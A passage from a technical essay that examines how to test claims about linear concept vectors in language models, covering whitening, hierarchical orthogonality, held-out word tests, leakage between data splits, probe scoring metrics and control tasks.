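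They also checked the assumption behind the estimate by plotting the scores of all 32,000 tokens on pairs of concepts. The scores were uncorrelated for separable concepts and correlated for the others. This is not independent evidence. Scoring tokens with the vector Cov(γ)⁻¹u for one concept and Cov(γ)⁻¹v for another gives a covariance of

uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹v = uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v

which is the causal inner product of u and v. The correlation in each plot therefore equals the cosine that they had already reported.

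Whitening finds the directions in which token vectors vary most and shrinks them relative to the rest. A more demanding check separates these two parts. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, built fake covariance matrices that kept the amounts of shrinking but applied them along random directions. They carried a concept vector over from one language to another and compared it with the vector estimated in the second language, using 17 models and four language pairs. Real whitening beat a method without whitening in 50.3% of the 68 combinations, and fake whitening did so in 51.0%. This doesn't support the idea that the directions matter. But both kinds of whitening improved the cosine by only about 0.001 on average, so the task provides little evidence about whether whitening measures angles between concepts correctly.

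Another result from the same experiments fits the theory rather well. Concept vectors computed from activations lay mostly in directions along which token vectors vary little, while differences between token vectors tended to lie in high-variance directions. Multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ produces this shift towards low-variance directions. In the four-token example, the gender vector (1, 0) has 72% of its squared length along the direction of greatest variance, and the converted vector (4, −4) has 5%. Acharya and colleagues propose their own explanation, that models move meaning into low-variance directions so that changing it disturbs grammar less.

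### The predicted shape of a hierarchy

Park and colleagues extended the argument from separable concepts to nested ones. Write ℓ(animal) for the animal vector in whitened coordinates. By definition, adding it to an activation leaves the odds between mammals and other animals unchanged. The vector that does change those odds is ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal), so the two must be at right angles:

ℓ(animal)·(ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

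For example, "animal" might be at (2, 0, 0), "mammal" at (2, 1.5, 0) and "bird" at (2, 0, 1.5). Subtracting "animal" from "mammal" leaves (0, 1.5, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal". But the mammal vector itself has a cosine of 0.8 with "animal" and 0.64 with "bird", because all three share the first entry. The theory therefore predicts cosines of zero for certain differences and clearly positive cosines between related categories.

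It also predicts that the vectors for the members of a natural category such as {mammal, bird, fish} form a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners (a triangle for three points, a tetrahedron for four). The argument is that a model should be able to make fish more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird. If the three vectors lay on one line, no step along that line could do this.

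Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors, using WordNet's noun categories in Gemma-2B. The values were close to zero, and verbs and LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results. When they centred the token vectors but did not whiten them, the cosines were no longer close to zero. They also plotted the token vectors for animals and plants in two and three dimensions, using word lists from ChatGPT because WordNet's subdivisions of "animal" include unfamiliar ones such as "chordate". In these plots, the vectors for mammals, birds and fish cluster around the corners of a triangle.

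### Opposites, nonsense and random numbers

Golechha and Schoots ran the same code on other word lists. For *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, they asked ChatGPT for words related to six emotions, such as "mirth" and "bliss" for joy and "anguish" and "melancholy" for sadness. They expected joy words to score negatively on the sadness vector because joy and sadness are opposites. But the joy words scored around zero, much as the animal theory predicts for unrelated words. They then made five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred words each, including "Random 1", which contains "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "submarine". These categories also produced right angles and simplices. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, written with Bushnaq, they replaced Gemma's trained token vectors with random ones and got the same patterns.

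The emotion result is less damaging than it looks. Park and colleagues define the sadness vector so that every word outside the category scores zero on it, including both "bliss" and "car". An opposite would have to score below zero only if the vector represented a scale from happy to sad. Golechha and Schoots object that right angles between opposites would make it impossible to steer a model both ways. But within the theory, one can steer both ways by subtracting the joy vector from the sadness vector and adding the difference with either sign. The emotion words do show that a right angle can't be used to distinguish an opposite from something unrelated.

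The nonsense categories and random vectors are the stronger objection, and the "blegg" example from *Intricacies* explains them. Give its six perpendicular token vectors length 1, and call the letters that are not bleggs, d, e and f, "rubes". Then divide the bleggs further, so that a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". Use the class mean as the vector of each category:

blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

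lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product of the first vector with the third is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. This works for any set S of n such tokens and any subset T with k members. The two means share k tokens, each with weight 1/k in one and 1/n in the other, so

mean(T)·mean(S) = k · (1/k) · (1/n) = 1/n = mean(S)·mean(S)

and mean(T) − mean(S) is exactly at right angles to mean(S). The post adds up token vectors instead of averaging them. With sums, the first dot product would be 1 − 3 = −2, so the argument needs means. Park and colleagues' estimator gives vectors close to means in whitened coordinates, so means are also the relevant case.

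All four right angles in their theorem follow for the invented words:

| Animal example | Letter example, with class means |
|---|---|
| animal ⊥ mammal − animal | blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| animal ⊥ bird − mammal | blegg·(nant − lant) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| animal − plant ⊥ bird − mammal | (blegg − rube)·(nant − lant) = 0 − 0 = 0 |
| animal − organism ⊥ mammal − animal | (blegg − letter)·(lant − blegg) = 0 − 0 = 0 |

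"Letter" is the mean of all six tokens. Nothing about the letters' meaning or use entered the calculation.

Part of the result holds even if the token vectors aren't at right angles. If each word in the parent category belongs to exactly one subcategory, the parent mean is the average of the subcategory means, weighted by size. The weighted average of (child − parent)·parent is therefore zero for any vectors. When concept vectors are class means, a plot of these dot products has to centre on zero, and only the spread around zero can carry information.

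The two-dimensional pictures have a similar problem. A reader pointed out in a comment under the same post that the mammal words help estimate both the animal vector and the mammal vector, so they are bound to score high on both. The reader also concluded from the published code that the vertical axis is the mammal vector minus its projection onto the animal vector, which would make the axes perpendicular by construction.

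Simplices are even easier to get. Three points fail to form a triangle only if they lie exactly on one line, and in 2,048 dimensions a handful of vectors will practically never line up that way. Golechha and colleagues cite a theorem under which it would take more than 10³⁰⁰ random categories before a new one was likely to fall inside the shape formed by the others.

### How close to zero is close

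Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be at right angles. But random vectors come near it. Draw two unit vectors at random in d dimensions. Their cosine is a sum of d products, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d², so it has mean 0 and a standard deviation of

1/√d

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.022 for d = 2,048. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.043 and 0.043, but larger values turn up by chance when there are many pairs. Gemma's 593 noun categories form 175,528 pairs, and the largest cosine among that many random pairs would be about 0.1.

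The formula assumes that vectors spread equally in all directions, which raw token vectors do not. If their covariance matrix is Σ, the typical size of a random cosine is roughly

√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If 50 directions contained all the variance in equal shares, this would be 1/√50 = 0.14, however many dimensions the model has. Whitening makes all variances equal and so brings the value down to 1/√d, the smallest possible. This is the precise sense in which, as Golechha and colleagues write, whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal. A drop in cosines after whitening would occur for random words too.

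### What shuffling and resampling exclude

In the first of several controls in their 2025 version, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosine between this "parent" and the difference (child minus "parent") was then far from zero, which they took as evidence that the right angles were not a by-product of high dimensions. Lee and colleagues object that this outcome is nearly automatic. A random category r is almost perpendicular to the child c, so r·(c − r) is about −r·r, which cannot be zero. If both vectors have the same length, the cosine is about −0.71, whatever the categories mean.

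In the second control, which is better, Park and colleagues shuffled the token vectors, so that "dog" might receive the vector of "Tuesday", but kept the word lists. They then compared the cosine between every pair of categories with the pair's distance in WordNet. Categories close together in WordNet had high cosines with the original vectors. After shuffling, the vectors of parent categories still resembled those of their children, but the vectors of siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" were nearly perpendicular.

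The six-token algebra explains both parts of the shuffled result. If token vectors are at right angles, the mean of a category of n words and the mean of a subcategory of k of those words have a cosine of √(k/n). A subcategory with a quarter of its parent's words therefore has a cosine of 0.5 with it, even if the words are unrelated. Siblings share no words, so their cosine is near zero. The similarity of siblings in the original vectors is therefore the evidence for meaning, because neither high dimensions nor shared words can produce it.

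At first, the vectors were still at right angles after shuffling. Park and colleagues explain this by set inclusion. The words under "mammal" are also under "animal", which is enough to produce right angles, as it was for the bleggs. To remove this effect, they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category. The cosines for the original vectors stayed close to zero, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2.

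A calculation gives the same figure. Suppose a parent has 100 words, of which 40 belong to a child. Draw 70 words for the parent and, independently, 28 for the child. On average 19.6 words end up in both samples. If the token vectors are at right angles and have length 1, then

child·parent = 19.6 / (28 × 70) = 0.0100

parent·parent = 1/70 = 0.0143

The two no longer match, and the cosine between the parent and the difference is −0.21. A smaller overlap hardly matters for real animal words, because they share a component that gives two samples of 70 nearly the same mean even where the words differ.

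Independent sampling therefore rules out set inclusion as the only cause, and a category of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary should fail this test. But any set of vectors in which related words resemble each other, for whatever reason, could still pass. Passing also doesn't show that the vector picks out animal words that weren't used to estimate it, which requires testing it on held-out words.

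### Hierarchies from word co-occurrence

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart identify one simple cause. Write P(i, j) for the probability that words i and j appear near each other in text, and P(i)P(j) for what their frequencies alone would lead one to expect. They measure the association between two words as

(P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

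which is 0 at the chance level and 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often as chance. On average, this number falls as words get further apart in WordNet. For a small family tree of organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967·e^(−1.235·distance), which gives 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps and 0.05 for three.

Nava and Wyart then constructed vectors whose dot products follow this kind of curve. These vectors encode only distances in the tree and the rate at which association falls. Nava and Wyart ran Park and colleagues' parent–child test on them, using a separate 70% of the words for each category. The cosines were again close to zero, and shuffling the parents moved them well away from it.

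Symmetry helps explain why a parent category's vector is nearly perpendicular to the differences between its children's vectors and its own. If the vectors are class means, the dot products of the parent with these differences must average to zero. If the sibling categories are also equally large and equally far from each other, the dot products are all equal, so each difference is perpendicular to the parent. Real trees are less regular, and even the constructed vectors gave cosines that were only approximately zero.

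Gemma-2B's token vectors also fit the account. Nava and Wyart sampled WordNet trees of 15 words each, up to 5,000 for each starting word, and compared the main directions of variation among Gemma's vectors with those the curve predicts. The match was much better than for shuffled labels, with or without whitening. Their derivation covers word2vec, a 2013 method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, but they have no corresponding theory of how a language model is trained.

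The animal vector can still reflect meaning under this account. Words for animals appear together largely because of what they mean, and a model that learns from such patterns may well come to use the resulting vector. But Park and colleagues derived the right angles from the claim that one can change "animal" without disturbing the concepts below it. If word statistics alone produce the same angles, observing the angles cannot show that this claim about function is true.

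### Controls for a cosine claim

Anyone reporting a cosine should state the inner product and the origin, since both are choices. Beyond that, each rival explanation has a control of its own:

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The coordinates produce the result | Repeat with ordinary cosines, and with whitening along random directions |
| The two word lists share words | Shuffle the token vectors and keep the lists; then draw separate words for each category |
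| High dimension and the estimator produce the result | Run the whole procedure on random token vectors |
| Any list of similar words would do | Use nonsense lists matched in size, word frequency and part of speech |
| Word co-occurrence is enough | Run the procedure on word2vec vectors trained on comparable text |

Matching the nonsense lists matters because Park and colleagues' estimator compares a category with the centre of the whole vocabulary. "Toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" share no category, but they are all English nouns for concrete things, unlike most tokens. The vector for "random 1" may therefore partly represent "concrete English noun". An animal vector that outscores lists of random tokens might do so for the same reason. Comparing it with lists of other concrete nouns would remove that advantage.

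A claim that a cosine is zero also needs a split-half check, because vectors that are mostly noise are nearly perpendicular too. Suppose someone reports a cosine of 0.03 between vectors for "polite" and "honest" and concludes that a model represents the two independently. If vectors computed from two halves of the "polite" words have a cosine of 0.8, the procedure can detect a relation, and the 0.03 is some evidence for that conclusion. If their cosine is only 0.05, the 0.03 is uninformative.

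## Testing the vector on held-out words

A split-half check compares two vectors estimated from different words. One can also use the same split to estimate a vector from one part of the words and see how it scores the other part. If a vector represents "is an animal", it should give "otter" a high score even though "otter" wasn't used to estimate it. Concept vectors can be at right angles to each other without scoring held-out words correctly.

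### The procedure and its prediction

Park and colleagues ran this test on every category in their WordNet lists:

1. Split the category's tokens at random into 70% for training and 30% for testing.
2. Estimate the vector ℓ from the training tokens alone.
3. Compute a score s(y) for each test token and for a set of random tokens from the vocabulary.
4. Compare the two sets of scores.

The score divides a dot product by the squared length of the vector:

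s(y) = g(y)·ℓ / ‖ℓ‖²

Here g(y) is the token's vector after centring and whitening. Park and colleagues predict a score of 1 for every token in the category and 0 for every other token. The score divides by the squared length of ℓ because ℓ is defined to have length b, the dot product of each member's vector with the unit vector in ℓ's direction. Each member's dot product with ℓ is therefore b². In the invented model from the first section, the animal vector is (2, 0), with a squared length of 4. "Cat" at (2, 1) and "horse" at (2, 0) both have a dot product of 4 with it, so they score 1. "Car" at (0, 1) has a dot product of 0, so it scores 0.

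Only the test tokens' scores can show that the prediction is false. The estimator scales ℓ so that the training tokens' scores average exactly 1, whatever the tokens mean. Centring makes the whole vocabulary's scores average 0 on any vector, so the scores of a large random sample will average close to 0. A narrow spread among the training scores is also nearly guaranteed. With 35 training words from a category of fifty, there is almost always a direction in 2,048 dimensions on which all 35 have the same score.

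For the 593 noun categories in Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues plotted the mean and standard deviation of each group of scores. They describe the test means as near 1 and conclude that vectors exist for "most" of the categories. After they shuffled the token vectors, the test means fell to about 0. The 364 verb categories, and the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, gave similar results. They don't report an average test score or a cut-off for how close to 1 a category must come, so "most" has no exact meaning.

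### Why held-out scores fall short of 1

Some shortfall is inevitable, because the vector partly fits the peculiarities of its training words. In the noise model from the second section, a new token has an expected dot product of ‖μ‖² with the class mean m, where μ is the part that the tokens have in common. Dividing by the squared length of m gives the same expression as for the cosine between two independent estimates:

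s ≈ 1/(1 + k), where k = dσ²/(n‖μ‖²)

The formula is easier to use in terms of f, the share of the tokens' squared length that comes from their common part:

s ≈ nf / (nf + 1 − f)

If the common part, f, is 5%, a vector estimated from 35 tokens gives held-out tokens an average score of 0.65, and one estimated from 700 tokens gives them 0.97. Even if f is only 1%, a vector estimated from 700 tokens gives them 0.88. A large category whose words have little in common can therefore score close to 1, well above a small category whose words have more in common.

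For this reason, it helps to report how far the test tokens lie from the rest of the vocabulary. After whitening, the scores of the whole vocabulary have a standard deviation of 1/‖ℓ‖. Suppose a category's tokens have the average squared length, 2,048 in Gemma-2B. With 700 training tokens and f = 1%, held-out tokens score 0.88 and lie about 4 standard deviations above the vocabulary's average. With 35 training tokens and f = 20%, they score 0.90 and lie about 19 standard deviations above it. The scores are almost equal, but the second category is much easier to tell apart from other words.

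### What right angles miss

The "bleggs" of the previous section, the letters a, b and c in a model with six perpendicular token vectors, satisfied every right angle in the theory. Now leave c out and estimate the blegg vector from a and b:

blegg = (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Its squared length is 1/2. The letters a and b each have a dot product of 1/2 with it and score 1. The held-out letter c scores 0, exactly like the non-bleggs d, e and f. Yet the right angles remain among the categories that still have training tokens. For example, the vector for "lant", the category that contains only a, gives

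blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0

The same happens with longer lists. If 100 tokens have unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions and we average 70 of the vectors, each of the other 30 tokens has an expected score of 0, with a standard deviation of √(70/2048) = 0.18. The average of those 30 scores will usually be within 0.07 of 0, which is easy to distinguish from 1.

Golechha and colleagues checked their nonsense lists for right angles and simplices, but did not test them on held-out words. In a trained model, such a list would probably score above 0, because its words are all concrete English nouns. If this shared trait accounts for 1% of the word vectors' squared length, a list of 70 training words would score 0.41. An animal vector from a list of the same size should score clearly higher.

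The published plots of animals and mammals can't replace this test because, as the reader objected, the mammal words helped define the animal axis. Park and colleagues confirm in an appendix that they estimated the vectors for those plots from all the words, without holding any out.

A vector can also pass the held-out test for reasons unrelated to how a language model works. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* repeated the test on Gemma's token vectors and on vectors constructed to encode only word association. In both cases, held-out members scored higher than random or shuffled tokens, although the scores of the constructed vectors varied more. The test can therefore show that the vectors for a list of words have something in common, but not that the model uses what they share as a concept.

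### Shortcuts to a high score

Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms to their word lists, so "dog" can appear in a list as four tokens: "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs". If a 70/30 split assigns each token separately, then when one of the four is held out, at least one of the other three is in the training set about 97% of the time.

This alone can produce a respectable score. Imagine a long nonsense list in which different words are at right angles, but the four forms of each word have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. On average, 2.1 of a token's three other forms are in the training set, and the expected held-out score is

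(2.1 × 0.5) / (1 + 2.1 × 0.5) = 0.51

All forms of a word should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a vector built from "dog" may score well on "dogs" because of the similar spelling rather than the meaning. Shuffling the token vectors doesn't expose this problem, because it removes the similarity between "dog" and "dogs" along with the similarity between "dog" and "cat". The score falls to 0 whether the original score came from meaning or from spelling. Near-synonyms such as "rabbit" and "bunny" should also stay together, which is fairly easy with WordNet because it already groups words into sets of synonyms.

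The choice of non-members matters as much. A random token may be a word fragment, a punctuation mark or a word from another language, so an animal word differs from it in many ways besides being an animal. Suppose the first entry of a vector is 3 for English nouns and the second is 2 for animals. The mean of the English animal words is then (3, 2), with a squared length of 13, and other tokens get these scores:

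| Token | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "otter" (held out) | (3, 2) | 13/13 = 1 |
| "chair" | (3, 0) | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| "chien" (French for "dog") | (0, 2) | 4/13 = 0.31 |
| "ing" (word fragment) | (0, 0) | 0 |

This vector fits the prediction perfectly when tested against word fragments, but it ranks "chair" above the French word for "dog". Since the theory predicts 0 for every non-member, the comparison set can instead consist of nouns like "chair", matched to the animal words in grammatical number and capitalisation. It should also match them in frequency, because animal words with their own token tend to be common.

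Ambiguous words make both low and high scores harder to interpret. The WordNet list for a category includes every word that has at least one sense in it, so "seal" and "crane" count as animals. But each token has a single vector for all its senses. If "seal" gets a low score, the animal vector may be poor, or the token's vector may mostly reflect seals on letters and pipes. An ambiguous word in the comparison set may score above 0 because it has an animal sense that the analyst overlooked.

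Nava and Wyart avoided this problem by using only words with one possible place in their hierarchy. The words also had to appear as strings in Gemma's vocabulary. These requirements left only 21 starting concepts with enough eligible words below them for a complete tree of 15 words, although 144 had enough for a tree of seven. Removing ambiguous words makes a failure easier to interpret, but any success then applies only to unambiguous words.

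### Stricter splits

Even after these corrections, a meaningless category can pass a test that uses a random split. For example, a list might combine fifty fruits at (2, 0) with fifty currencies at (0, 2). A training set with equal numbers of each has a mean of (1, 1), whose squared length is 2. Every held-out fruit and currency has a dot product of 2 with that mean, so they all score 1. They score well because the training set includes other fruits and other currencies, so the two groups don't need to have anything in common.

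Leaving out a whole subcategory exposes this. A vector estimated from the currencies alone gives every fruit a score of 0. For real animals, the theory predicts something better. Suppose mammals are at (2, 1.5, 0, 0), birds at (2, 0, 1.5, 0) and fish at (2, 0, 0, 1.5), where the first entry is what all animals share. Estimating the animal vector from equal numbers of mammals and birds gives

ℓ = (2, 0.75, 0.75, 0)

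‖ℓ‖² = 5.125

Held-out mammals and birds score 1, while fish score 4/5.125 = 0.78. Fish score 0.22 lower because parts of the vector are specific to mammals and birds. If the training set had ten equally large subcategories instead of two, an unseen subcategory would score 0.95. A low score for an unseen subcategory can therefore mean that the training set was too narrow, so it is best to repeat the test with each subcategory left out in turn.

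The words can also be split by language in the same way. A vector computed from English words should also score "chien" and "Hund" at 1, because under the theory the animal concept is independent of language. In the table above, "chien" scored only 0.31, so the vector depends heavily on English. WordNet's English lists don't include "chien" as an animal word, so the analyst has to add foreign words to detect this.

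When the examples are sentences instead of tokens, the same template or topic can appear on both sides of the split. Said and colleagues kept each topic on one side, which removes part of the problem. A harder test is to estimate the vector from one kind of text, such as product reviews, and apply it to another, such as private letters.

Another option is to test combinations of properties that never occurred in training. *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018) examined which properties word vectors capture, and found "dangerous" among those they do capture but no representation of perceptual properties such as colour. The four items in its title form a useful test set, because danger and being an animal vary separately. Put them in a space whose first entry is 1 for animals and whose second is 1 for dangerous things:

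| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | tiger (1, 1) | zebra (1, 0) |
| Object | firearm (0, 1) | kitchen knife (0, 0) |

Subtracting kitchen knives from tigers gives the vector (1, 1), which separates held-out tigers from held-out knives without error. But it gives zebras and firearms the same score, because it mixes "dangerous" with "animal". Subtracting zebras from tigers gives (0, 1), which scores firearms at 1 and kitchen knives at 0 even though the training set contained no objects. A vector must separate danger from the kind of thing that is dangerous to get this result.

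### Categories that need several directions

Words in one category may vary along several directions. In *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, Lee (2015) described categories such as countries or composers using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that best summarise a set of vectors. Each category's words lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, which Lee used to look for new members.

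To test a subspace on held-out words, one can measure its capture rate, the share of a new word's squared length that lies inside it:

capture rate = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

The columns of U are k perpendicular vectors of length 1, and v is the vector of the new word. For example, the word vector (3, 4) has a capture rate of 9/25 = 36% in the subspace along the first axis.

With k directions in d dimensions, the expected capture rate for a random vector is k/d, so what counts as a high rate depends on the number of dimensions. Lee gives 50 to 300 dimensions as the usual range for word vectors of the time. Ten directions would capture an average of 20% of a random vector at d = 50 and about 3% at d = 300. For the training words, the rate always reaches 100% once k equals the number of training words.

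A high capture rate on held-out words is also weaker evidence than a projection of 1. The rate is the same for v and −v, so it ignores the sign that a concept vector needs. The list of fruits and currencies also gets a high rate, since two directions capture both groups completely. And a subspace may contain a component that most words share, which gives words outside the category high rates too. Checking the rate for matched non-members is therefore as important here as it is for a single vector.

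### Graded concepts

Equal scores for all members suit a concept with clear membership, but they would be a failure for a graded concept such as size, because a whale should score higher than a mouse.

*Semantic projection* (2018) describes a method for concepts such as size. It uses GloVe vectors, which have 300 entries per word and were learned from about 42 billion words of web text. The size vector is the vector for "large" minus the vector for "small". Projecting each animal's vector onto the size vector places the animal on a scale from "small" to "large". All the animals are held out because only the adjectives determine the size vector.

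The test compares the words' projections onto the vector with people's ratings, since there are no predicted values like 0 and 1 to check them against. Suppose people rate the size of a mouse, a dog, a horse and a whale at 1, 3, 4 and 5, while the projections are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The projections put the horse above the whale but otherwise give the same order as the ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is 0.8. With only four animals, a random order would reach 0.8 or more in 4 of 24 cases, so a serious test needs many more words.

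Agreement with size ratings doesn't prove that the line represents size. Large animals are also often dangerous, so a line for danger could produce a similar order. Giraffes and wasps help distinguish the two, because giraffes are large but fairly harmless, while wasps are small but can sting. As with yes-or-no labels, disagreement among the raters also limits how closely any vector can match the ratings.

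### Names longer than one token

The projection test on token vectors does not work for names that span several tokens, such as "sea turtle". An analyst can instead give the model the name as text and use the activation at the name's last token, normally at a middle layer. The score is computed the same way, but the vector and its origin must also come from activations.

In 2026, Nava and Wyart gave Gemma and Llama names such as "Cat" and "Sea Turtle" without a surrounding sentence and recorded the activations at the middle layer. The activations' main directions of variation matched those predicted from the WordNet tree more closely than shuffled labels did, but much less closely than token vectors did. The match may be weak partly because they chose not to search for the best layer or add context. They tested the layout of the whole tree, and a category can fit that layout even if its held-out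 names don't score near 1.

Nava and Wyart also cite a 2026 study, *Linear representations of hierarchical concepts in language models*, in which Sakata and colleagues found that a linear transformation of a model's activations can predict the representation of a general term from that of a more specific one. Such a transformation has many more free parameters than a single vector, so testing it on held-out names matters even more.

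Names of more than one word can also leak information from the training set to the test set. "Polar bear" and "brown bear" end in the same word, and the activation at that word surely carries information about the word itself. If the two names are split between the training and test sets, a vector for the word "bear" could be mistaken for a vector for animals. Keeping all names with the same final word in the same set prevents this. "Teddy bear" and "hot dog" are good non-members because they end in animal words but don't name animals.

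Some concepts can't be tested with a list of words, even if the list includes longer names. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that it is unclear how to define "truthfulness" or "sycophancy" through pairs of single tokens. Truth is a property of statements, so a list of words can't exemplify it the way a list of animal names exemplifies "animal". The held-out examples therefore have to be labelled statements, and the test is how well a probe classifies their activations.

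## Scoring how well a probe reads the concept

An analyst tests a probe by comparing its answers with the labels. The most familiar measure, the share of correct answers, is misleading when the concept is rare.

### Rare concepts

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 tokens in a text refer to animals. A probe flags 90 of them, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 tokens, which makes 495 false alarms. It classifies 9,495 tokens correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%, which is lower than the 99% accuracy of a rule that never flags a token.

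Recall is the share of animal tokens that the probe flags, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really are animal tokens, here 90 out of 585, or 15%. Precision depends on the base rate π, the share of positive examples in the data. With recall r and false-alarm rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On a test set with as many animal tokens as other tokens, the same probe has a precision of 95%. A probe is therefore likely to raise far more false alarms in ordinary text than its precision on a balanced test set suggests.

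The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The probe's F1 is 0.26, and the correlation between its predictions and the labels is 0.36. F1 needs a baseline too, because a rule that always predicts "yes" gets 0.67 when half the examples are positive and 0.02 when 1% are.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can be computed without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, counting ties as half. If the probe outputs only "yes" or "no", its AUC is the average of its sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%), or 0.925. This value is the same at every base rate, so a probe with this AUC could have a precision of 15% or 95%, depending on how common the concept is.

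### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A wrong name for a vector should also score lower than the right one. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores for this by changing the labels while leaving the activations alone. The missing-labels test removed a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "mammal" for an animal vector. The extra-labels test doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a name that is too broad, such as "living thing". If the original name was right, both changes should lower the score. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases.

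The table shows why some scores fail. It assumes a perfect animal detector, a text in which 1% of tokens refer to animals, half as many mammal tokens, and twice as many tokens for living things:

| Score | Labelled "mammal" | Labelled "animal" | Labelled "living thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 100% | 99% |
| Precision | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.997 | 1 | 0.75 |
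| F1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.70 |

Recall can't detect a name that is too narrow, and precision can't detect one that is too broad. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they predict the activation from the label.) A probe's AUC also fails on names that are too narrow. The "mammal" label lowers it by only 0.0025 here, and by a tenth of that if animals are ten times rarer. Accuracy and Spearman's rank correlation failed the tests for both narrow and broad names, and the difference between the average activation with and without the concept failed the test for narrow names.

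F1, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and intersection over union all passed both tests. Intersection over union always ranks candidates in the same order as F1. The area under the precision–recall curve also passed, although the version for probes can miss a name that is too broad when about half of all examples are positive. These scores passed again when the team replaced the random changes with real subcategories and supercategories from WordNet.

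Passing is only a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passed, but adding 1 to every activation made it almost useless for identifying the right concept, while the other scores didn't change. Correlation was the best at ranking the right names above wrong ones on units whose concept was known, which were mostly in the final layers of classifiers.

Even a good score can mislead if the examples are poorly chosen. Correlation failed the extra-labels test when half of the examples were those with the highest activations. Many researchers show people only the examples with the highest activations and ask whether the name fits. This measures the vector's precision, so "animal" would look perfect for a vector that responds only to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that used a score that passes both tests.

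### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A probe with at least as many weights as training examples can fit almost any labels. Testing on new sentences doesn't fully solve this problem if they reuse words from the training set, because the probe may have memorised which words were labelled positive.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation by giving each word a random label. Their real task was to assign one of 45 parts of speech, such as "plural noun", to each word in a sentence. In the control task, each word received a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar can't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. They defined

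selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained the probes on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

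The larger network scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points higher on random ones, so its slightly better accuracy is poor evidence that the activations contain grammatical information that a linear probe can't read. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity. Linear probes were more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), so the two measures rank the layers differently.

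The same control works for "is an animal" if each word gets a random "yes" or "no", with "yes" as frequent as in the real labels. The control is informative only if the test words also appear in training, because no probe can predict the random labels of new words better than chance.

Control tasks have drawn two objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Its own probe reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Any probe can memorise more easily when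 the activations make the word easy to identify, so selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe.

### Did it learn a correlated property?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. But a comparison with random labels can't rule out that the probe detects a correlated property instead. Suppose half the sentences in a collection are about animals, and 80% of those are long while 80% of the others are short. A probe that detects only length gets 80% right. If we shuffle the labels across all sentences, a new probe gets about 50% right. The selectivity is the difference, 30 points, which looks good even though the first probe has learned nothing about animals.

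A better control shuffles the labels separately among the long sentences and among the short ones. This keeps the relation between length and label but removes any other relation between the labels and animals. A probe trained on these labels also reaches 80%, so the selectivity is zero.

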